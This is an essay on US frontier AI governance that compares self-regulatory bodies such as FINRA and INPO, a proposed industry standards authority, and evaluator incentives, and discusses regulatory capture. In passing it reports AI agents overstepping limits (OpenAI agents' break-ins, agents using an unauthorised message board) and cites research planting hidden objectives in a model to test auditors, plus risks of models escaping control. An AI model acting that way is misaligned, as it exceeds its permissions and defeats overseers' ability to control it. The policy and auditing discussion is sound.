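FINRA's power comes from federal law. Congress authorised self-regulatory associations of brokers in 1938, and a brokerage that deals with the public now generally has to belong to FINRA. FINRA can inspect a member's records and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. An expelled firm loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can discipline it for failing to enforce those rules.

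These powers depend on one another. If membership were optional, a brokerage facing a large fine could resign. If FINRA couldn't expel anyone, a member could refuse to pay. Without SEC oversight, the brokers who fund FINRA could press it to relax its rules, and nobody would have the authority to object.

In 2024 a federal appeals court also limited what FINRA can do by itself. It held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't exercise that much government power unsupervised. A private AI body that decided which models Americans could use would face a similar legal challenge. A federal agency would probably have to review its refusals, and to do that well the agency would need experts who understood the tests. An industry-funded body would reduce the government's need for technical staff but not remove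 it.

Public supervision also gives a self-regulator some protection from competition law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law by making its members cut their telephone connections to an outside dealer without giving him a hearing. The exchange lost even though a federal statute gave it regulatory duties. If three AI companies agreed to shut a fourth out of the market for poor safety, they would have no such statute to cite in their defense.

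### A body without government oversight

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a federally supervised body. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

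OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

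As 李 describes the plan, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. The group didn't expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round, though it might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out any enforcement powers.

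Certification is the part of the plan most likely to affect independence. The companies would fund the body that decides who is qualified to audit them, so an auditor that was strict with one of them might worry about losing its certificate. Independent leadership could reduce this problem, but there are few independent candidates. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Another, Beth Barnes, runs METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. Both are respected researchers, and their overlapping roles mostly reflect how small the field is. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list of candidates.

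#### The White House accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the internal and external reports. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine.

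The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* found little in these commitments that the leading developers had not already promised. It suggested that another clause, which has the companies meet regularly to establish safety standards, might matter more. Amodei had said that such talks might require a narrow antitrust waiver, and a lawsuit already accuses four of the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The accord might help the companies defend their meetings, but it does not exempt them from antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission is one of the agencies that would enforce that law against them, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want exemptions, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

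*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contends that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped voluntary safety promises over the past two years. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" and noted that new models now arrive within weeks of each other.

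#### What has started since

By early December the three companies had not announced the launch of SAFA. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the accord's signatories would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

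The next day in London, King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had helped write. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms "proportionate" to their roles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation. Their best-known supporter in the industry was Hassabis, who had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind.

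| | Public regulator above it | Compulsory membership | Power to expel or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | SEC | Yes, for brokerages that deal with the public | Yes, subject to SEC review |
| Hassabis's proposal | Federal oversight, agency not named | Not at first; later every frontier model sold in the US | Not at first; later a model that fails could not be deployed |
| SAFA, as planned | None | Undecided | None announced |
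| White House accord | Officials follow progress but have no legal power over it | No | No |

Only Hassabis's proposal would have all three features, and only once it became compulsory, which would presumably require an act of Congress. SAFA could still be useful before then. Common definitions of an incident or a competent audit would save a future regulator months of work, and a company that rejected a standard it had helped to write would at least be embarrassed. But SAFA couldn't do much about a company that accepted the embarrassment or never joined.

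### Nuclear operators and Boeing

The best-known success among industry-run bodies is in American nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sends experts to inspect and grade each plant every couple of years. It keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their peers did, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

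According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the operators cooperated because each believed that one more serious accident, at any plant, could turn the public against all of them. Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little until the NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that control room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the top executives left.

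AI companies also share some of the consequences of each other's failures. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents, for example, increased pressure to regulate all of them. But most nuclear utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so a utility could tell others how it had fixed a safety problem without losing customers to them. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and a detailed account of how a model fails can reveal a lot about how its developer trained it. AI companies also have no regulator equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

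The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a strong public regulator isn't enough. Boeing couldn't sell the aircraft without the FAA's approval, but employees on Boeing's payroll did much of the FAA's checking.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX described a simulator test of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure. The FAA could have demanded changes if it had known about the test, but it relied for that information on people whose careers depended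 on Boeing.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in India tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system and randomly chose the others for a new one, which differed in four ways:

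- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers went back to some of the plants, also chosen at random, and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

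Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The overall improvement was modest, but the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

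The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. That makes it risky for legislators to copy only some of the changes. For example, if the threat of a back-check caused most of the effect, random assignment alone might achieve little.

#### How far the result carries over

The conflict of interest is at least as strong in AI, because an evaluator might have only five possible customers, whereas an auditor in Gujarat risked losing one of many small clients. The signatories of the White House accord are now hiring auditors under roughly the system that failed in Gujarat. The accord's version is weaker because its auditors report to the company's own board, while the auditors in Gujarat had to report to a regulator.

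Back-checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. Engineers can measure the same chimney twice, and the second reading shows whether the first was reported honestly. Some AI tests can be repeated in a similar way. For example, a second team can check whether a model finds the flaws in a given piece of software, as long as the team has the same version of the model and similar tools. But no instrument can check a claim that a model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control. An evaluator could put the figure too low and never find out, because a model with a higher chance of escaping might still not escape.

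One partial solution is to test evaluators on models with known faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret goal, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data. A regulator could secretly include similar models in an evaluator's ordinary work and count how many faults it found. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so a good score would be better evidence of basic competence and effort than of an ability to find every fault.

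Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. If only three organisations can assess loss of control and two of them have ties to the developer, only one is left to assign. The auditors' reports in Gujarat mattered because the regulator could fine or close plants. Honest reports about AI models would change companies' behaviour less if no regulator could act on them, although customers, investors and courts might react to published reports.

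### Who should choose and pay AI evaluators?

Anthropic's June framework comes closest to the Gujarat system. Anthropic recommends assigning evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. The framework also lists government funding or a common industry fund for evaluators, ratings based on the rigour of their public reasoning, and waiting periods before they can take jobs with developers. Evaluators would have to publish their reviews and could generally criticise the company in them, so a developer couldn't hide a bad result. But most of these safeguards are suggestions, and the framework includes no routine back-check.

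Under Anthropic's October draft bill, the developer would pay its evaluator directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. This rule prevents the most direct kind of bribe, but the evaluator would still have a strong financial reason to please the developer. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. A harsh report wouldn't reduce this year's fee, but it could cost the evaluator $20 million in future work. The Gujarat plants' auditors understood what their clients wanted even without fees that depended on their findings.

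**Embedded evaluators.** In a September 12 post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". OpenAI made a similar promise. Permanent access would help with dangers that arise before release. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in July might have noticed agents using an unauthorised message board, whereas an annual auditor would have learned of it only afterwards. One team's failure to find the hidden goal in Marks and colleagues' experiment also shows how much access can matter.

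Access doesn't make an evaluator independent, though. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can choose agreeable ones or end the arrangement, and evaluators who share an office with its staff for years may come to share their views. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces a similar problem at nuclear plants, where it stations its own inspectors, pays them itself, and moves them after at most seven years. An AI regulator could likewise place, pay and rotate embedded evaluators, even if a private organisation employed them.

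According to Fladgate, Elon Musk suggested that competing companies test each other's models before release. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a reason to look hard for them, but they also have reasons to exaggerate what they find and to learn whatever they can about the model. Or they might go easy on each other, since each would know that its own model would be tested too.

Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves. California's SB 813, on designating risk assessors, and AB 1405, on registering auditors, address that weakness. As first introduced, SB 813 would also have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits, which would have made an assessor's approval more valuable and leniency more tempting. Approving assessors controls who can enter the market, but developers can still choose the most lenient assessor on the approved list.

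#### Regulatory markets

A more ambitious version would turn evaluators into private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set target results, such as a maximum rate for a given type of accident. It would license private regulators that had shown they could achieve those targets, and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets.

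Private regulators are appealing because they can raise salaries and change their methods faster than an agency can. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are partly based on this idea. But private regulators profit from regulating well only if the government can tell which of them are doing a good job. For common harms, it could compare accident rates. For a catastrophe that has never happened, every private regulator would have the same perfect record, and AI companies would have an incentive to choose the least demanding one.

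#### Paying for vigilance

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled how a government should pay private regulators in such a market. They used evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. A regulator can invest in thorough evaluation or save the money. A company can build safely, cut corners, or adjust its behaviour to how thorough its regulator is.

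Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe system they catch can backfire. In the model, companies learn to behave safely when they face a thorough regulator, so that regulator catches nothing and earns nothing. Careless regulators spend less and occasionally earn a bounty by catching a company that has stopped worrying about them. Over time, careless regulators and unsafe companies both become more common.

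Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator unless the government finds that the regulator missed something it should have caught, a scheme they call vigilant incentives. A thorough regulator then earns its fee even when its client is safe, which is the outcome the government wants.

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives differ. A thorough evaluation costs $2 million more than a careless one. A company builds safely if its evaluator is thorough and cuts corners if its evaluator is careless. The careless evaluator catches the corner-cutting 10% of the time. The bounty is $10 million and the regular fee is $5 million. When an evaluator misses an unsafe system, the government finds out 60% of the time.

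| Payment rule | Thorough evaluator earns ($ million) | Careless evaluator earns ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for every evaluation | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Bounty only for catching an unsafe system | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Fee for every evaluation, lost if the government finds a miss | 3.0 | 2.3 |

A thorough evaluator makes more money than a careless one only under the last rule, and only if the government finds at least about 44% of the misses. Below that, the careless evaluator keeps its fee often enough to make more. A larger fee would lower the threshold, to about 22% for a $10 million fee. Fining evaluators for misses would have a similar effect.

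The model is a simplification, and nobody has tested it on real AI evaluators. Companies may not know how thorough their evaluator is, and researchers may care about their reputations or about preventing disasters as well as money. But the model supports back-checks, since the best payment rule depends on the government catching evaluators' mistakes. SAFA and the White House accord include no such check. Anthropic's draft bill would stop the Commerce Department from setting the standards that define a mistake.

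This is also a reason to build up public testing before relying on a private market. ARI argues that the government must provide independent assurance itself at first, because the private market is immature, and approve private assurers only later while keeping the power to step in. Anthropic would start with private evaluators, and wrote in June that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or even replace them. If the private market comes first, no one will be able to check the early evaluators, whose habits and methods later ones are likely to copy. If the government comes first, though, developers might wait a long time for tests from an agency with $10 million a year. A small team that only rechecked a random sample of private evaluations would cost much less than one that tested every model, and it could start with cyber abilities, where a second measurement is already possible.

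## Are the proposals regulatory capture?

Some critics of the companies' proposals say the rules would be so burdensome that only the largest developers could afford to follow them. Others make nearly the opposite complaint, that the rules would be too weak to stop those developers from doing what they want. Both groups use the term regulatory capture, and scholars apply it to both problems.

### What counts as capture

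The classic account of regulatory capture is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If a rule raises every air fare by $2, no passenger loses enough to fight it, but a handful of airlines share the whole gain, so they lobby for it. Stigler expected that any industry with enough political power would use that power to keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new airline onto the main American routes since its creation in 1938.

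A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). For example, a safety rule might cost an established AI company $1 per customer and a newcomer $5. If the newcomer has to raise its price by $5, the established company can raise its own by $4 and earn $3 more from each customer, while still becoming $1 cheaper relative to the newcomer. So a company's willingness to pay for the rules it proposes doesn't prove good faith.

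Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes the coalitions behind such rules. Baptists supported American bans on Sunday liquor sales because they thought the sales immoral, and bootleggers supported the bans because they sold more when the shops were closed. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, casting people who fear a catastrophe as the Baptists and chief executives who would gain from barriers to entry as the bootleggers. The comparison helps explain how a law gets passed, but not whether it is a good law, since bootleggers can profit from a good law too.

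Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought scholars were too quick to infer capture from the fact that an industry had benefited. They ask for evidence of three things:

- a defensible account of what the public interest requires
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- intent and action by the industry that could plausibly have caused the shift

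They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps the public but less than it should. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry works to weaken regulation instead of using it against competitors. A company that persuades Congress to pass an empty law, or none, could therefore have captured policy just as the airlines did.

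### The case that the rules protect incumbents

David Sacks has made the accusation most persistently. In October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to the aggregator Freedom Bunker. In August 2026 he called the plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA a "DMV for AI" and predicted that models would wait in a queue for testing while China caught up.

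Sacks made his fullest argument in a post of September 13, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. The day before, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman had agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are a duopoly at the frontier and can slow it whenever they like. He added that they have commercial reasons to do so, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack would expose the companies to huge lawsuits. He therefore saw no honest reason for them to ask for an approval process, an exemption from antitrust law, or evaluators to police competitors who are behind them. He would credit them with goodwill if they slowed down without these conditions, and would otherwise conclude that they had wanted regulatory capture all along.

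Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts audits, whose fixed costs burden startups most, with liability. Liability grows with the harm a company's products do, so it would cost Anthropic much more than a small rival. The column points out that in his September essay, Amodei asked for audits and did not mention product liability. This argument is better than the observation that regulation is expensive, because it predicts which kind of regulation an incumbent would choose.

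Defenders of open models worry about rules that open developers couldn't satisfy however much they spent. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't vet the people who use it, watch for misuse, or recall it. A law that required these things would in effect forbid covered developers from releasing models openly.

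An exemption for small companies wouldn't solve this problem. It wouldn't cover Meta, which made over $60 billion in profit last year, according to Townhall. It also wouldn't help a startup that builds products on someone else's open model, because the startup would lose the model even if it were exempt itself. Townhall's column estimates that Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and argues that the gap will close unless Washington prevents this.

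#### Critics on the left

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but objects that Amodei wants the government to require of everyone the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which gives Anthropic an advantage. He expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Karpf also thinks that people a company has invited in can't usefully watch it. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, but also calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation.

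Sacks fears a new regulator, while Karpf wants regulators that the industry didn't design. Karpf cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could enforce existing law much more aggressively. But both Sacks and Karpf want AI companies to be liable for the harm their products do, so both would have good reason to be suspicious if a company asked for audits in place of liability.

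### How good are the replies?

Anthropic usually answers that startups are exempt. When endorsing California's SB 53, it praised the bill for sparing smaller companies, which are less likely to build powerful models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's November principles would likewise apply only to frontier companies, and that following the rules wouldn't excuse them from civil liability. This answers the Townhall column's objection about liability, at least on paper, but doesn't help users of open models.

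The companies can also say that the rules would bind them first, but this is weak evidence against capture. Anthropic describes SB 53 as turning practices that responsible developers already follow into law, so that no company can quietly abandon them when competition intensifies. This is a reasonable purpose, but if Anthropic already does what the law requires, the law costs it almost nothing and most of the new cost falls on its competitors. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts that an incumbent would support this kind of rule.

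A rule that would hurt its sponsor is better evidence against regulatory capture. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model can help build its successor would most hurt a company whose models are already speeding up its research. Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused general releases of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

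Anthropic has therefore done part of what Sacks dared it to do in September, by slowing down without waiting for a law. The delay doesn't show that the company is disinterested, because better security also protects its business and Amodei describes such measures as experiments that the company could end. But a company that wanted regulation only to hold back its competitors would probably not give them six extra weeks.

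Many people outside the companies want the same rules or stricter ones. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 when Anthropic and OpenAI did not, and argued in the European Union that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), several AI safety experts call Amodei's November plan too weak to prevent the most dangerous advances.

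Townhall's column questions how independent such people are, because Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both investors in Anthropic, also fund much of the AI safety movement. The overlap is real and is a good reason to ask safety groups who funds them, but it explains their demands poorly. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Tallinn has helped to fund and which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In October, in a comment that thezvi reprinted, Soares condemned Anthropic's draft bill for making it harder for courts to block a dangerous model. An investor trying to protect a stake in Anthropic would presumably fund groups less opposed to the company's interests.

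Not all researchers without a stake in a frontier company want more regulation, though. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, oppose licensing partly because it could concentrate the industry. Support from outsiders shows that there are honest reasons for a proposal, but not that the proposal is good or that its corporate sponsors share those reasons.

### What compliance would cost

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one. Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $10 million a year for auditors, lawyers and extra testing. That is 50% of revenue for a company with $20 million a year, 2% for one with $500 million, and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. If the law applied to all three, the smallest would probably close or sell itself to the largest.

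Anthropic's June framework would apply to developers of very large models if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The table shows how these thresholds affect the burden on a company whose research spending is below the $1 billion limit. The last column uses a much higher cost, explained below.

| Yearly AI revenue | $10 million cost, law covers everyone | $10 million cost, Anthropic's thresholds | $200 million cost, Anthropic's thresholds |
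|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | Exempt | Exempt |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% |

The threshold completely removes the worst case, but compliance costs still jump when a company crosses it. Suppose a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs, which are $10 million a year above the threshold. Its profit would be $50 million just below $500 million in revenue and $40 million just above it, and wouldn't return to $50 million until revenue reached $600 million. A company in that range has a reason to delay growing, or to sell itself to a competitor that already has a compliance department. Congress could soften the jump by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

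The test based on research spending would cover a young company with $20 million in revenue that spends $1.1 billion on research. Compliance would again cost half its revenue, but that $10 million would be less than 1% of its research budget. Investors who have given a company over a billion dollars can give it another $10 million, so revenue is a misleading measure of what such companies can afford.

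The $10 million figure might also be far too low. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to be an evaluator. If a law required every covered company to buy a similar service, a company just over the threshold would spend 40% of its revenue on it. A smaller company with fewer models would presumably need less, and the contract may cover more than a law would require. Still, the accusers' argument would be much stronger if Congress or an agency treated what Anthropic can afford as the minimum for everyone.

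Delay is less of a problem for small companies. If a 30-day review costs every company one month of sales from a new model, the loss is roughly the same share of revenue for all of them. Sacks's queue could still favour incumbents, because a company with several successful models on sale can survive a long review, while a newcomer waiting to launch its only product might run out of money. A newcomer small enough to be exempt wouldn't face the queue, so this danger too applies only above the threshold.

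### How companies influence the rules

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking what capture would look like in American AI policy and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They were less concerned about barriers to entry, the subject of most public accusations of capture.

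Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13. Influence over academics, such as through research funding, came up in 10, and information management, which includes controlling what officials learn about a company's technology, came up in nine. The status of AI companies, which can make officials inclined to defer to them, and influence over the media came up in seven each.

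These numbers measure how often experts raised each channel, not how much it changed policy. The sample is small, and the interviews predate the large political spending of 2026. But the study identifies kinds of influence that would not appear in records of lobbying payments. A company that publishes the first detailed framework for a problem has set much of the agenda even if nobody adopts its text. The narrow list of risks in most frontier bills might be an example.

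#### OpenAI in Brussels

The best-documented case of lobbying for weaker rules comes from Europe. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not inherently high-risk. An early version of the AI Act might have classed general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have subjected them to requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. Billy Perrigo obtained the paper for TIME and described it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and gave their developers fewer duties.

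TIME published the story a month after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which made him look hypocritical. But the white paper was eight months older than his testimony, and a company can consistently want strict rules for future models and light ones for GPT-3. The episode is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted and did, but weaker evidence that it got its way. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to know how much difference OpenAI made, and the European Union later gave developers of the largest general-purpose models extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting.

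#### Money on both sides

OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. The industry spent far more on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts.

The largest network, Leading the Future, received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. This made Andreessen, who warned of bootleggers in 2023, one of the largest donors in the fight over AI regulation. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that the groups are independent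 of them, but OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

When Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress, an affiliate of Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and he lost. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely withdrew, putting only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, according to thezvi. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest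 general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The spending shows that the industry is divided over regulation. Companies and investors put more money behind the side that wants less of it. If money decided the outcome, the result would probably be weak rules or none, which is also what Wei and colleagues' experts feared most. A hostile critic could read Anthropic's donations as an attempt to raise its rivals' costs, and the donations alone can't rule that out. The November results suggest that the spending achieved less than donors hoped, though a candidate who saw what happened to Bores might still hesitate to sponsor an AI bill.

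The two companies also lobby against each other. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic angered White House staff in 2025 by urging members of Congress to vote against the ban on state AI laws. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supports an AI safety bill that OpenAI objects to, according to *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* (PYMNTS). OpenAI asked legislators to consider a requirement like the one in Illinois instead.

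#### State laws that resemble company policies

CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that the strictest state bills failed, while the more modest ones that became law match what the industry already does. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed too great a risk. Legislators removed that ban and a requirement for outside evaluation, which had met fierce opposition. The signed law also lacks the first version's whistleblower protections. After California enacted the milder SB 53, RAISE and the Massachusetts bill quickly came to resemble it.

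This could be corrosive capture, but a legislature that knows little about frontier models may also sensibly start with precautions somebody has already tried. CSIS favours an explanation it calls coevolution, in which the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups advised many governments at the same time. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped the ban on deploying risky models both because the industry opposed it and because they worried it was too prescriptive.

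The innocent explanation would be more reassuring if industry practice were good. CSIS cites an assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI that rated every company's risk management as weak or very weak, with the best scoring 34%. A law that copies such practices keeps companies from getting worse but does little to improve them. Illinois's law is a partial exception because it requires outside audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

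### Three provisions under Carpenter and Moss's test

A proposal can contain both sensible and self-serving provisions, so the test is more useful when applied to one provision at a time. There is no federal frontier AI law to examine, so the test can show at most an attempt at capture in Congress.

#### The size threshold

The public has an interest in rules that cover dangerous models without driving harmless companies out of business. Anthropic's threshold does well at protecting harmless companies. It exempts the startups that an incumbent trying to block entry would most want to burden, so it is poor evidence of the kind of capture that Stigler and Sacks describe.

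The proposal also doesn't seem designed to exempt Anthropic. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to CSIS, public estimates in May 2026 put only three models above that threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about 15 more between 10^25 and 10^26, though companies often keep their figures secret. Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25, which would cover more large developers and leave less room for argument about whether its own models count.

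The threshold does less for safety because it exempts a small company with a dangerous model. The European Union addresses this by letting its AI Office designate smaller models as risky. California considered and dropped a slower version, in which the attorney general would have needed the legislature's approval. The exemption could harm the public, but small companies benefit from it most, and there is no sign that they lobbied for it. It therefore does not meet the last part of the test for capture, which requires intent and action by those who gain. This conclusion would change if the incumbents later asked Congress to lower the financial limits or to make small companies buy the same audits.

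#### Preemption

It is harder to agree on what the public interest requires here, because a single national rulebook saves money but state laws protect people when Congress does nothing. One defensible standard is the one Anthropic set out in June, that a federal law should override state laws only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

Anthropic's October draft appears to fail that standard, as Bores objected. He also called it weaker than some existing state laws in its reporting deadlines, its treatment of internal use and the types of risk it covers. Cimino replied that courts could halt internal use, which answers part of that criticism.

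There is more evidence of intent for OpenAI than for Anthropic. In March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state law in return for voluntary cooperation, which would have left the public with no binding rules. Anthropic lobbied against preemption that year and has supported several state laws. Cimino's explanation for the draft, that Congress may refuse to pass anything without some preemption, is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the draft had traded state authority for something stronger than the FRONTIER Act already offered. In November, Amodei said that states should be free to go beyond federal law, and Anthropic would easily pass the test if it supported a bill that allowed this.

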